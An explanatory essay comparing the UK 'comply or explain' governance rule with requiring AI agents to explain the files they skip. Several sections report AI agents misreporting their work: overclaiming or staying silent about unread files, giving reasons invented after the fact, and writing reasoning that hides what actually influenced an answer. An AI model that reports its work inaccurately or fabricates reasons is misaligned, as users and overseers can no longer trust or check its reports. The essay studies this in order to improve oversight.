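# Requiring AI agents to justify omissions, and whether the explanations become boilerplate

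## What a duty to explain is, and what an AI agent's report contains

A duty to explain lets people depart from a standard if they disclose the departure and give their reasons. The best-known example is "comply or explain", the system under which companies listed in the United Kingdom have reported since 1993 on how their boards are run. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as file readers and command lines. Agents often leave part of a task undone, and a user can put a similar duty on them by asking what they skipped and why. The companies' record is the natural place to start because it covers three decades, while agents of this kind are only a few years old.

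### Where comply or explain comes from

In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC, which now writes the UK's governance code), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Adrian Cadbury to examine how British companies controlled and reported their finances. Investors were losing confidence in company accounts. *Access the report*, Cambridge Judge Business School's page on the committee's origins, points in particular to the sudden collapses of two companies whose published accounts had looked healthy, the wallpaper group Coloroll and Asil Nadir's Polly Peck consortium.

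The Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) contained a Code of Best Practice for boards. The committee proposed that every listed company state in its annual report whether it followed the Code, and give reasons wherever it did not. Shareholders would then know where their company stood and could press for change, while a small company that could not yet meet some recommendations could explain why. The committee preferred this to a statute, which it argued would set a minimum standard that boards would be more likely to meet in letter than in spirit. It warned that legislation would probably follow if companies ignored the scheme. Countries including Switzerland and Bangladesh have since adopted their own codes, according to the FRC's *Comply or Explain 20th Anniversary of the UK Corporate Governance Code*.

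The 1992 scheme required boards to comment only on the items they did not follow. Under a rule like that, a board or an AI agent that says nothing about an item is in effect stating that it complied.

The current version, the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024*, contains principles and provisions. Principles are broad aims. Principle G, for example, says that no individual or small group should dominate the board's decisions. Provisions are specific recommendations that support those aims. Under Provision 9, the chair should be independent on appointment, and one person should not be both chair and chief executive. A company can depart from a provision but not from a principle. If its chief executive also chairs the board, it has to disclose a departure from Provision 9 and still show how it keeps that person from dominating the board's decisions.

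The obligation comes from a separate document. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets the conditions for a UK stock market listing, and its *UKLR 6.6 Annual financial report* requires a listed company to describe how it has applied the principles, in a way that lets shareholders evaluate what it did. The company must also state whether it complied with every relevant provision throughout the year. It may decline to follow a provision, but it must then state which one, for how long, and why.

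### Who judges the reasons

A company that fails to disclose a departure breaks a listing obligation, and the Cadbury Committee expected that the penalty might, in some cases, include a published censure. A company that discloses the departure but gives a poor reason answers to its shareholders, who elect the directors and can vote them out. The European Commission once suggested that regulators should decide whether an explanation was complete enough. The FRC objected in *What constitutes an explanation under 'comply or explain'?* (2012), its account of meetings between companies and investors. It argued that companies address their explanations to shareholders, who should accept or reject them. Auditors review the compliance statement for only seven provisions, six of them from the Code's section on audit, risk and internal control.

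The listing rule does not define what counts as a reason. In 2012 the FRC imagined a board that combines the roles of chair and chief executive and explains only that it considered this right for the company. That would be a reason "in a technical sense", but shareholders would learn almost nothing from it. Boilerplate is wording like this, which would fit many companies equally well. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) sets out criteria for a good explanation and reproduces a real example of boilerplate, in which the non-executive directors had determined that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively".

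A specific explanation contains facts about the case that a reader could check. Rolls-Royce appointed Irene Dorner to chair its pay committee before she had served the recommended twelve months on such a committee. The FRC reprints the company's explanation as a good example. It included the date she joined the committee, the six meetings she had attended, and her two years running human resources for a workforce of 55,000.

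### Agent, log and report

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to review the 40 files of a billing program for security flaws.

The agent first lists the folder and gets back 40 file names. It then issues a command to open the first file. Software around the model runs the command and adds the file's text to the model's context, which is the text the model uses to produce its next step. The model issues another command, and the cycle repeats. It can also search every file at once for a word such as "password", which adds only the matching lines to its context, or hand a batch of files to a second agent. Eventually it stops issuing commands and writes a closing message. By then it has read 31 files and received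 no text from the other nine.

An agent's run leaves a log and a report. The log records the agent's tool calls and their results. The surrounding software keeps the log, so it does not depend on what the agent later writes about the run. The report is the agent's closing message, written by the same model that did the work, and nothing ensures that the report matches the log.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' final accounts with their logs on tasks much like this one, including a security audit of a billing service. It counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file appeared in a tool result. A file name in a folder listing did not count. The test is mechanical and requires no theory of the model's intentions. It is also lenient, so the 31 touched files might include several that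 the agent barely looked at. A log can show only which text reached the model, not how well the model examined it for flaws. That is enough to establish that the model did not examine the other nine files, since their contents never reached it.

### Why the report is often all that anyone reads

A user could open the log, but longer runs produce longer logs. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so log length is mainly a problem for ambitious jobs. New users let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests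 they were still watching but no longer vetting each step.

In early 2026 Claude Code's display also began to show a line such as "Read 4 files" instead of listing the files by name. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, explained that longer runs produced more output than users could take in, and that the file paths were still available in a fuller display mode. Several users replied that the bare count was useless to them because they used the names to check whether the agent was looking in the right place. In the 40-file review, a user could tell from a count of 31 that nine files were missing, but not which ones.

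Reading the log does not always help. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which people found plain records of an agent's actions cumbersome for checking its work. An interface designed to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Developers who took part in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) coped with the volume by glancing over outputs, the agent's rationales and summaries of changes, much of which was the agent's own prose.

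Some users may not want to hear about omissions either. In Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), Cat Wu recalled reading every permission prompt very carefully when the product was new, and described delegating far more of the work now. Wu also said that people really dislike it when the agent says it has finished two parts out of five and asks whether to continue, and that the team was building tests to catch this behaviour. The complaint is about stopping early rather than candour, but a developer who tunes an agent not to stop early might also make it less candid about what it left out.

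### Four ways to treat nine unread files

Requested work that the agent did not do is an omission. The report on the billing program can treat its nine omissions in four ways:

- disclose them with a reason ("I did not open the nine files in the vendor folder because they are third-party code");
- disclose them without a reason ("I reviewed 31 of the 40 files");
- stay silent, listing the flaws found and leaving the scope of the review unmentioned;
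- claim the work ("I reviewed all 40 files").

The claim to have reviewed all 40 files is an overclaim, a statement that the agent did work that the log shows it did not do. An absence declaration, such as "nothing remains open", is the agent's equivalent of "we complied in full". If nine files were unread, this declaration would be just as false, even though it doesn't mention any particular file.

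An earlier edition of the regulator's guidance, the FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2021), describes companies that acknowledged a departure and explained it fully, and others that acknowledged one but explained it only partly or not at all. Several more did not acknowledge their departures, and some of those claimed full compliance.

Smyth and colleagues sort incomplete reviews under three labels. They count a disclosure as an "admission" whether or not the agent gave a reason, so their figures cannot show how often agents explained themselves. They use "omission" for a report that doesn't mention the gap, while here it means the skipped work itself. They group silence and overclaiming together as misleading, and most of the incomplete reviews in their test fell into that group. The grouping seems fair because the prompts asked the agents to report how they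 had scoped the review. A user who has asked about scope and reads nothing about a gap will assume there was none, much as a shareholder assumes that a company followed a provision its annual report doesn't mention.

### Why a file goes unread

An agent may leave a file unread because it can't open it, for example when the file is encrypted or the system denies access. It may judge the file unnecessary, perhaps because it holds only test data. The run may hit a limit on time, money or context. Or the agent may miss the file because it works through the folder in batches and never reaches the last one, without ever considering whether to read it. People would usually call such a file "forgotten", though the word need not imply anything like human memory.

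If an agent was refused access to a file, the log contains an error message. If it says it ran out of budget, a reader can check that against the known limit. Smyth and colleagues, for instance, chose sets of files small enough to fit within every model's context, so an agent in their test that claimed to lack room would have been wrong. But the log looks the same whether the agent judged a file unnecessary or forgot it, since in both cases no tool call opens the file. A reader can tell which happened only if the agent wrote down its decision at the time.

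When an agent forgets a step, it had no reason for leaving it out. Any reason it gives is made up afterwards, and a plausible one is usually easy to find. Suppose an agent forgets to read nine files that happen to hold test data. "I skipped the test files as low-risk" would fit the log, and skipping them might even have been sensible, but the agent never made that decision. The accurate entry would be "I did not read these nine files, and I have no record of why", and a form with a compulsory box for reasons does not encourage the agent to write that.

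Boards have a milder form of this problem. They sometimes depart from a governance code without choosing to, as when a director resigns without notice and leaves too few independent members. But when a board chooses to keep a long-serving chair, it has normally made that decision at a meeting with minutes.

### The company rule applied to the agent

| Part of the duty | Listed company | Agent with 40 files |
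|---|---|---|
| Standard | The provisions of the Code | The instruction to review all 40 files |
| Departure | A provision that the company does not follow | The nine unread files |
| Explanation | Reasons in the annual report | Reasons in the closing report |
| Reader | Shareholders | The user |
| Outside check | Auditors, for seven provisions | The log, for every file |
| Sanction | Censure for hiding a departure; votes against directors for a poor reason | The user rejects or repeats the work, or nothing happens |

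The comparison with the Code is loose in places. The Code gives companies permission in advance to depart from its provisions. A user who asks for a review of 40 files gives the agent no such permission unless the request also says that the agent may skip files if it names them and explains why. The Code's principles also have a counterpart, which is the user's aim of learning about the flaws in the files. An agent could open every file and still miss them.

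The comparison is weakest on sanctions. Directors can lose their posts and reputations when shareholders reject their reasons. An agent has nothing comparable at stake in a single run, so any pressure has to come from the developer who trains it or from a user who notices the gap. But the user can check a claim of full compliance against the agent's log, a step-by-step record of a kind shareholders have never had.

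Requiring an agent to disclose what it skipped, and why, may give its overseers useful information, or it may mostly produce stock phrases and false claims of completeness. One view is that the requirement makes the work more careful and shows overseers where to look. Sceptics expect that explanations required again and again will turn into stock phrases that fit any case. A third view is that explanations are useful only where somebody checks them and a bad one has consequences.

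## The case that having to explain improves oversight

The case for requiring explanations combines four claims:

- A fixed rule fits some cases badly, so allowing exceptions with reasons works better than either a rigid rule or no rule.
- People who expect to justify a choice think harder before making it.
- A stated reason is a claim that somebody can later check and hold against its author.
- Disclosing a gap tells the reader where to look, even if the reason given for it is weak.

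Psychologists have spent decades testing whether people think harder when they expect to explain themselves. The other three claims rest mostly on argument.

### Why allow exceptions at all

People write rules before they see the cases. A user who tells an agent to read all 40 files of the billing program may not know that nine of them are an unmodified copy of a public library. The agent can find this out once it opens the folder. Under a rigid rule, it reads the nine files anyway and wastes the user's time. With no rule, it can skip any file, and the user may never learn of it.

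When an agent must explain its omissions, it can still decide what to skip based on what it has seen, and the user gets a record of the decision. The user can use these records to improve the instruction, for example by removing the vendor folder from it if the agent repeatedly skips that folder for the same reason. The UK regulator makes a stronger claim about companies, that a well-explained departure can show better governance than tick-box compliance.

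Some exceptions will be bad, though, and all of them need explanations. The argument holds only where the benefit of good exceptions outweighs the harm from bad ones plus the work of writing and reading explanations. An exception to a provision might save a small company from having to recruit extra directors, but an exception for an agent may save only the minute it needs to read nine more files. If a flaw in one of those files could expose customers' card details, the user should probably require the agent to read all 40, with exceptions only for files it can't open.

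*Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter on designing accountability systems, describes political debates in which people favour "no-excuses" accountability for those they distrust and allow more for uncertainty with those they trust. Similarly, a user who has caught an agent overclaiming might reasonably stop accepting its reasons.

### What expecting to explain does to people

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify oneself to others. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Hall (2015) notes that the review contains evidence of both improvement and harm. Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people expect to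 answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they do not know, and when they feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested how audience and prior commitment affected 325 people. Participants gave their views on four issues, including capital punishment and university tuition. Some believed their answers were anonymous, while others expected to justify them in a recorded conversation with someone whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Some participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before taking a position, and others did so afterwards.

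Two scorers then rated the complexity of those thoughts from 1 to 7. A participant who saw only one side of an issue scored 1, and one who saw two sides without connecting them scored 3. The averages were:

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
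| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among people who wrote before taking a position, an audience with unknown views raised the score by about half a point. The reported test statistics imply a difference of roughly 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. Among people who had already taken a position, expecting to explain it made their thinking simpler, and they mostly listed reasons why they were right. When participants knew the audience's views and had time to think first, they moved their answers towards those views. On a seven-point scale of liberalism, the average was 4.8 with no audience, 5.5 with a liberal one and 4.4 with a conservative one.

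Complex thinking is not necessarily accurate, and even the highest average was near the bottom of the scale. All the accountable participants knew from the start that they would have to explain themselves, so the experiment did not test an unexpected demand. But if people justify themselves whenever they think after committing, they should also do so when the demand arrives after the decision, because they have already committed. Tetlock and colleagues also describe an experiment by Fox and Staw on people managing a failing policy. Those with insecure jobs and a sceptical board to answer to were the most likely to put more resources into the policy.

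### How well the effect holds up

*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016 and finds that accountability has many desirable effects on decisions and behaviour. However, *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* reports that 83% of the psychological research took place in laboratories and 73% used students, who respond more strongly to accountability than professionals do.

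That second paper reports three experiments in the Netherlands, two of them with professionals. Participants read 18 pieces of evidence about a chief executive whose semi-public organisation had gone bankrupt. Half the evidence pointed to mismanagement and half away from it. Participants could not take notes and afterwards had to give a judgement and support it from memory. In the experiments with students and regulators, a notice that someone would assess their judgements had no effect, and debriefings suggested some participants had missed it.

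In the third experiment, with 85 judges and other legal professionals, the researchers made the demand harder to overlook. Participants in the accountable group expected to explain themselves face to face to colleagues and professors. They recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer errors. If the groups were about equal in size, the differences were roughly 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations. But the accountable group was no more likely to weigh the evidence in a connected argument instead of listing points. Expecting to explain themselves seems to have made participants more attentive without changing how they reasoned.

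*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) found no such benefit. In its first experiment, 144 people learned over 250 rounds to estimate how toxic a bug was from features such as the length of its legs. One group had to justify 20 of those estimates, at unpredictable moments, well enough for another person to reproduce them. This group's accuracy was no different from that of people who didn't have to justify their estimates. The results from the learning phase were about five times as likely if justification had no effect on errors as if it had one. A second experiment, in which the features combined in a simpler way, found no benefit either. The only effect of justifying an estimate was that people were less confident in it.

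Participants in the bug task saw the correct answer after every round and earned money for accuracy, so they already had good reasons to concentrate. The judges got neither feedback nor payment for accuracy. A duty to explain may help most when there is no other incentive to be careful, which would make it more useful for long jobs that nobody grades.

### Explaining the process or answering for the result

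Process accountability means judging people on how they reached a decision, and outcome accountability means judging them on how the decision turned out. Asking an agent which files it skipped and why is process accountability, while grading it on how many real flaws it found is outcome accountability.

*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers's chapter on intelligence analysts, gives the arguments for holding people accountable for their process and for their results. The argument for process is that results depend partly on luck and people learn to manipulate the measure. When the food company H. J. Heinz paid division managers bonuses only if earnings rose each year, the managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and prepaying for services, at a cost to the company. The argument for results is that people who answer for their process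 can spend their effort on looking rigorous, while those who answer for results are free to find better methods than the official ones.

Having to explain the decision process may also restrain self-interest. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes a simulation by Pitesa and Thau in which people invested on behalf of clients. Those who expected to explain how they had decided made fewer choices that favoured themselves at the client's expense than those who expected to explain the likely outcome.

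Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found no overall difference between process and outcome accountability. Process accountability did better on simple tasks, by 0.96 standard deviations, and outcome accountability did better on complex ones, by 0.48. Results varied widely even among experiments with the same level of task complexity. Only three experiments used simple tasks, and the paper's table lists no participants under process accountability for one of them, so the 0.96 figure deserves little weight. *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* found a similar pattern in three experiments of its own, where process accountability had an advantage that disappeared on complex tasks. These comparisons don't show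 whether either kind of accountability is better than none.

Accountability for process and accountability for results can also work together. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) found that people in a forecasting tournament who answered for both made more accurate forecasts than those who answered for process alone. Process accountability improved how well forecasters shared knowledge. For the billing program, a user could ask for a list of unread files. Recognising a flaw is harder than opening every file, so the user could also plant a few known flaws to see whether the agent finds them.

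### What a stated reason gives the reader

Suppose the agent reports that it did not open the nine files in the vendor folder because they are third-party code. The user can check the log to see whether the agent opened them, as Smyth and colleagues did for the agents in their test, and can open the files to see whether they are third-party code.

Neither check reveals the agent's real reason for skipping the files. That reason may not matter if the user only wants to know whether skipping them was safe. It matters more for the next job, because an agent that forgets harmless files may later forget an important one.

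*Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* suggests that stating reasons publicly might also lead people to act more consistently with them, because inconsistency looks hypocritical. Participants in that experiment gave their reasons privately, so the idea remains untested. An agent's consistency is easier to examine, because the log will show whether it skipped nine files as third-party code but opened five others of the same kind.

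Even a poor reason can be useful if it comes with the names of the files, since the user can read nine files instead of 40. But a reason can also steer the user away from the problem. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, built a simulated supply chain of six AI agents, planted a fault at one step, and had another model try to work out from the agents' reports where the fault began. With one of the two models that played the agents, no agent named the right step in 59.5% of the episodes. In those episodes, the auditing model found the right step only 4.1% of the time from the reports, compared with 60.3% from the original documents.

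Deleting the one clause that named the suspected step raised accuracy from 4.1% to 45.2% when the agents' suspicions did not include the right step, but lowered it from 70.5% to 55.7% when they did. The readers in this experiment were models, and people may rely less on a stated conclusion. For agents' reports, the result suggests a difference between stating an omission and judging its importance. "I did not open these nine files" tells the user what was not checked, while "these nine files are low-risk" may persuade the user not to look.

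### Whether a duty stated in advance changes an agent's work

Reasoned exceptions, checkable claims and named gaps are useful whether or not the author is a person, but whether expecting to explain makes the author more careful may depend on that. If the user tells the agent at the start that it must explain omissions, the instruction is part of the text from which the model produces every later step, so it could lead the agent to keep a list of unread files or to open more of them. If the user asks only at the end, the request can change only the report, unless the agent goes back to the files. The same applies to a confession, a separate self-report that a developer requests after the main answer and rewards in training only for honesty.

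No known study tests whether stating the duty in advance changes the work or only the report. The nearest evidence comes from Arslan, who told some agents that each was individually responsible for flagging problems and others that they shared the responsibility. The results did not support the main prediction, that sharing responsibility would do more damage as more organisations joined the chain. In an exploratory analysis, individual responsibility widened the gap between alarm rates on faulty and clean cases by 3.8 percentage points with one model and 5.9 with the other. A paragraph of instructions may therefore affect the work slightly. But every agent had the same duty to report, so the comparison can't show the effect of the duty itself.

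There is also reason to doubt that the human mechanism carries over to AI agents. In the 1989 experiment, the people who thought in the most complex ways for an unknown audience tended to have high social anxiety, which suggests that concern about how they would look caused some of the effect. Wang (2026) argues in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* that a model has nothing to gain or lose, so other people's opinions can influence it only as information.

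Models respond to an audience's stated views. In twelve settings, Wang gave models the role of an auditor estimating a company's reserves, then had someone dispute each estimate without offering new evidence. The models moved their estimates when the challenge came from the partner in charge, a colleague or a reviewer from another firm. Most did not change their estimates for the client's finance chief. Hinting at a career benefit made the models less willing to change. The challenges came after the first estimate, so the experiment did not test whether expecting a challenge improves the work. It suggests that a user who wants an independent account of what the agent skipped should avoid saying which omissions would be acceptable.

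A simple, direct test would give the 40-file task to three groups of agents: one never asked to explain omissions, one told at the start that it must, and one told only after finishing. If the logs show that agents told at the start opened more files than the others, the requirement changed how they did the task. It changed only their reports if they opened the same number and disclosed more of the gaps.

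## The case that required explanations turn into formulas

Sceptics expect compulsory explanations to lose their content for several reasons. Writers copy wording that others have accepted, and it gradually stops matching the practice it describes. Readers accept anything that looks like a reason, and writers often think of the reason only after making the decision.

### Copying wording that others have accepted

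In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (1983) gave three reasons why organisations in the same field tend to resemble each other: political pressure and the need for legitimacy, the shared norms of professions, and imitation, which they regarded as a standard response to uncertainty.

Imitation matters most for explanations. A board that keeps a long-serving chair does not know which reason its shareholders will accept, though it may know that a competitor published a certain sentence last year and nobody objected. Copying that sentence is easy and safe, but because it fits both companies, it gives shareholders little information about either.

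Some evidence suggests that boards behave this way. Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts (2009), in *Applying 'Comply-or-Explain'*, studied how British and German companies explained their departures from governance codes. Drawing partly on later interviews, they suggested that companies compare themselves with others of similar size and follow their precedents when writing these explanations. However, Beckert (2010) argues that the mechanisms DiMaggio and Powell described, including imitation, can also make organisations less alike.

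### When the reason separates from the practice

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders consider them proper. Daily work often follows other rules. Close inspection would expose the gap, so organisations keep the two apart, a practice they called decoupling. One example is the economic analysis a company attaches to its plans. "Though no one may read, understand, or believe them", such analyses reassure investors, and if the plan fails, managers can point to them as proof that they acted prudently. Accrediting agencies and trustees help maintain this separation because they often accept an organisation's credentials instead of inspecting its work.

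Meyer and Rowan wrote about departments and procedures, but a company could treat an explanation the same way. It could write a paragraph on why its chair remains independent and reprint it every year, whatever the chair does.

They expected decoupling mainly where outsiders find it hard to judge the product. It is much easier to inspect a car than what a school has taught. Similarly, if an agent leaves out half of a program, the program will probably fail its tests, but if it leaves nine files out of a security review and reports no flaws, the result looks the same as a complete review of sound code. On this argument, empty explanations should be more common in reviews and research than in work that a test can check.

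### Readers who accept the form of a reason

The best-known evidence about readers comes from an experiment at a photocopier. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, approached 120 people who were about to use a copier at a New York university and asked to go first. The experimenter had 5 or 20 pages to copy. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if more. Some people heard no reason, some heard a real one, and some heard "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new. The table gives the share who agreed and the size of each group.

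| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Langer and her colleagues concluded that people often respond to the form of a request unless granting it takes some effort.

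Popular accounts tend to leave out the large favours and rarely mention how few people were involved. The effect of the empty reason is that 14 people agreed instead of 9. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, combined the two sizes of favour and got agreement rates of 37.5% with no reason, 50% with the empty one and 62.5% with the real one. The 12.5-point difference between the first two has a standard error of 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

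Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran four studies with the same method and did not reproduce the result, though they were not exact replications because she used different reasons. In the first, people agreed less often when the stranger said "because I don't want to wait" than when the stranger said "because I feel really sick", so they were paying attention to the content. Langer's team replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a weaker claim than the one that made the original experiment famous.

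*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether empty explanations make people trust software more. Thirty people used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and the third saw real ones about calories and nutrition, along with how certain the app was. Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Nobody in the first group chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

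With ten people per group, these numbers are only suggestive. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, make a similar argument using a chess assistant. Their empty explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", and their useful one was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". They conclude that most explanations raise users' satisfaction whatever their quality. But Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that weak explanations led people to underestimate an image classifier's accuracy. A poor reason can therefore reduce trust in whoever gives it, at least when the reader notices that it makes little sense.

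These results support a limited version of the sceptics' claim. A reader with little at stake may accept an empty reason, and a user glancing at the end of a routine report is often in that position. The same user would probably read more carefully if the nine unread files handled card payments.

### Reasons written after the decision

A company describes its departures in an annual report, often months after deciding on them. By then the board has already decided to keep the chair and needs a reason that makes the decision look sensible, much like the people in the 1989 experiment who had already taken a position.

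Seidl and colleagues caution that a company's stated reason may not be its real one. In a later version of their study, *Applying the ‘comply-or-explain' principle* (2013), they treat explanations as ways to make a company's actions look legitimate and sort them into "legitimacy tactics". Writing the explanation after the decision also encourages copying, because the actual causes may be varied and awkward to publish, while only a few reasons are known to satisfy shareholders.

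### What 257 companies wrote

The 2009 study covers compliance statements published in 2006 by the largest companies listed in London and Frankfurt, 129 British and 128 German. Two of the researchers separately sorted 708 departures by the kind of explanation given, then compared their results. German companies made about four-fifths of the departures. The table groups the researchers' categories and gives each group's share of all explanations, rounded to the nearest percent.

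| What the company wrote | UK | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed the departure and gave no reason | 15% | 39% |
| Described what it did instead, without a reason | 17% | 8% |
| Gave an empty justification | 9% | 9% |
| Objected to the provision itself | 7% | 19% |
| Gave a reason based on its situation, such as its size, structure or recent listing | 52% | 22% |
| Cited a general practical or legal problem | 1% | 2% |
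| Was unclear | 0% | 1% |

An empty justification is worded like a reason but doesn't give one. The German company CeWe Color explained one departure by saying it was maintaining its existing corporate practice. This only restates the departure, much like asking to use the copier "because I have to make copies". The FRC's example of boilerplate, a chair who "continues to lead the Board effectively", sounds better but also gives shareholders nothing to check.

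Some statements give a real argument that isn't specific to the company. Fresenius, a German healthcare group, declined to publish each manager's pay because it believed disclosure would limit its ability to vary pay by performance and responsibility. Any company could give the same reason. Seidl and colleagues class this as an objection to the provision itself, and point out that comply or explain was meant for companies that a provision did not fit, not for those that disagreed with it.

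Other explanations were short but informative. Several small German companies said they had not set up specialist committees because their supervisory boards were too small, often with just three members. A shareholder can count the members and judge whether a committee would make sense.

Among companies that gave a reason, about one in seven British reasons and one in six German ones were empty. This is a substantial minority, but most of the reasons were not formulas. British companies had to give reasons, while German law required only disclosure, although the German code recommended an explanation. If sceptics were right that compulsion turns silence into empty phrases, the British share of empty justifications should have been higher. It was about the same, and British companies gave far more reasons based on their own situation.

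The countries differed in other ways, however. The British companies were larger, their code had existed for over a decade, and big institutional investors were reading the statements. The study covers a single year, so it cannot show whether explanations became more formulaic over time. It also didn't compare the statements' wording, as later researchers did with plagiarism software.

### Why a model may be more prone to formulas

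A board's explanations take up the time of directors, lawyers and a company secretary. A model can add a fluent reason to its report by writing a few more words, but finding out whether the reason is true may take extra work, such as opening the file. An agent with little budget left can therefore write "these files are outside the scope of the review" with much less work than it would take to establish that they are.

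Companies also need time to copy each other, and some never do. One model can write thousands of reports for different users, and any habit of phrasing it picked up in training can appear in all of them. If the people who rated its answers during training preferred those with reasons, as the users of the diet app seem to have done, training could have strengthened the habit whether or not the reasons were informative. This risk is plausible, but the studies of companies and app users do not measure it.

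The most serious difference is that a model's stated reason may not describe what produced its behaviour. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence of this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They showed models several worked multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, even when another option was correct. Their explanations argued for the chosen option on its merits and almost never mentioned the pattern.

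Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a similar test on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked each question once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is candid.

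The evaluation group METR qualified this finding later that year in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. When METR used clues too complicated for a model to exploit without working through them in writing, the models' reasoning almost always showed that they had used the clue. This is encouraging for monitoring complex plans but less reassuring about omissions, because an agent can fail to open a file without writing out any reasoning.

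These experiments concern answers to questions and the reasoning that precedes them, not closing reports about skipped work, but a user could apply the same method to those reports. Suppose an agent reports that it skipped nine files because they were third-party code. The user could replace them with nine files the company wrote itself, in the same place in the folder, and run the task several more times. If the agent still skips the replacements, it probably didn't skip the originals because they were third-party code.

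This adds a danger that the company studies hardly address. A model can write a detailed but wrong explanation as easily as a vague one, which is what boards tend to write when they want to avoid a question.

### When the same words are the right words

Repeated wording is sometimes justified. Henkel, a German consumer goods company, gave its legal form as the reason for 15 departures, because that form required a different board structure. Fifteen different explanations would have been less accurate. Likewise, if nine files belong to one third-party library, one sentence should cover them all.

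Standard wording also makes reports easier to compare. If an agent always writes "access denied" for files it lacks permission to open, a user can count those cases across a hundred runs and fix the permissions. The pattern would be harder to see if the wording changed each time.

Repeated reasons can even improve the rule. British companies kept refusing to follow a provision of the corporate governance code that barred chairs from the committee that sets executive pay. The code's drafters eventually accepted that chairs could properly sit on the committee and changed the provision. They would have learned less if each company had disguised the same objection in different words.

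### The swap test

A reader can test whether an explanation is boilerplate by asking whether it would still be true if attached to a different omission, since repetition alone does not make it boilerplate.

The reader should first remove the names of the skipped files, since they would make even an empty reason look specific. The reader should then apply the remaining text to a file skipped for a different reason, such as an unread file of the company's own payment code.

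| Reason given | Attached to the payment file | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Not relevant to this review" | Nobody could easily show that it is false | Boilerplate |
| "Low priority given the overall scope" | Nobody could easily show that it is false | Boilerplate |
| "Unmodified third-party code" | False, because the company wrote the file | Specific |
| "The system denied access" | False, because the log contains no error | Specific |

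Trying an explanation on only one other omission can mislead, because the two may share a cause, so it is better to try several. An explanation that would be true of nearly all of them is boilerplate, while one that would be true only of those with the same cause is specific, however often the agent repeats it. Henkel's explanation is specific by this test, since it would be false for a company with an ordinary board structure. So is "I have no record of why", which would be false for any file where the agent had noted its decision at the time.

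The swap test measures whether a reason is specific, not whether it is true or good. "The files are encrypted" is specific even if the agent invented it, and so is "I skipped them because their names begin with V", though that is a poor reason to skip anything. A reader can apply the test with only the report, but has to open the log or the files to find out whether the reason is true.

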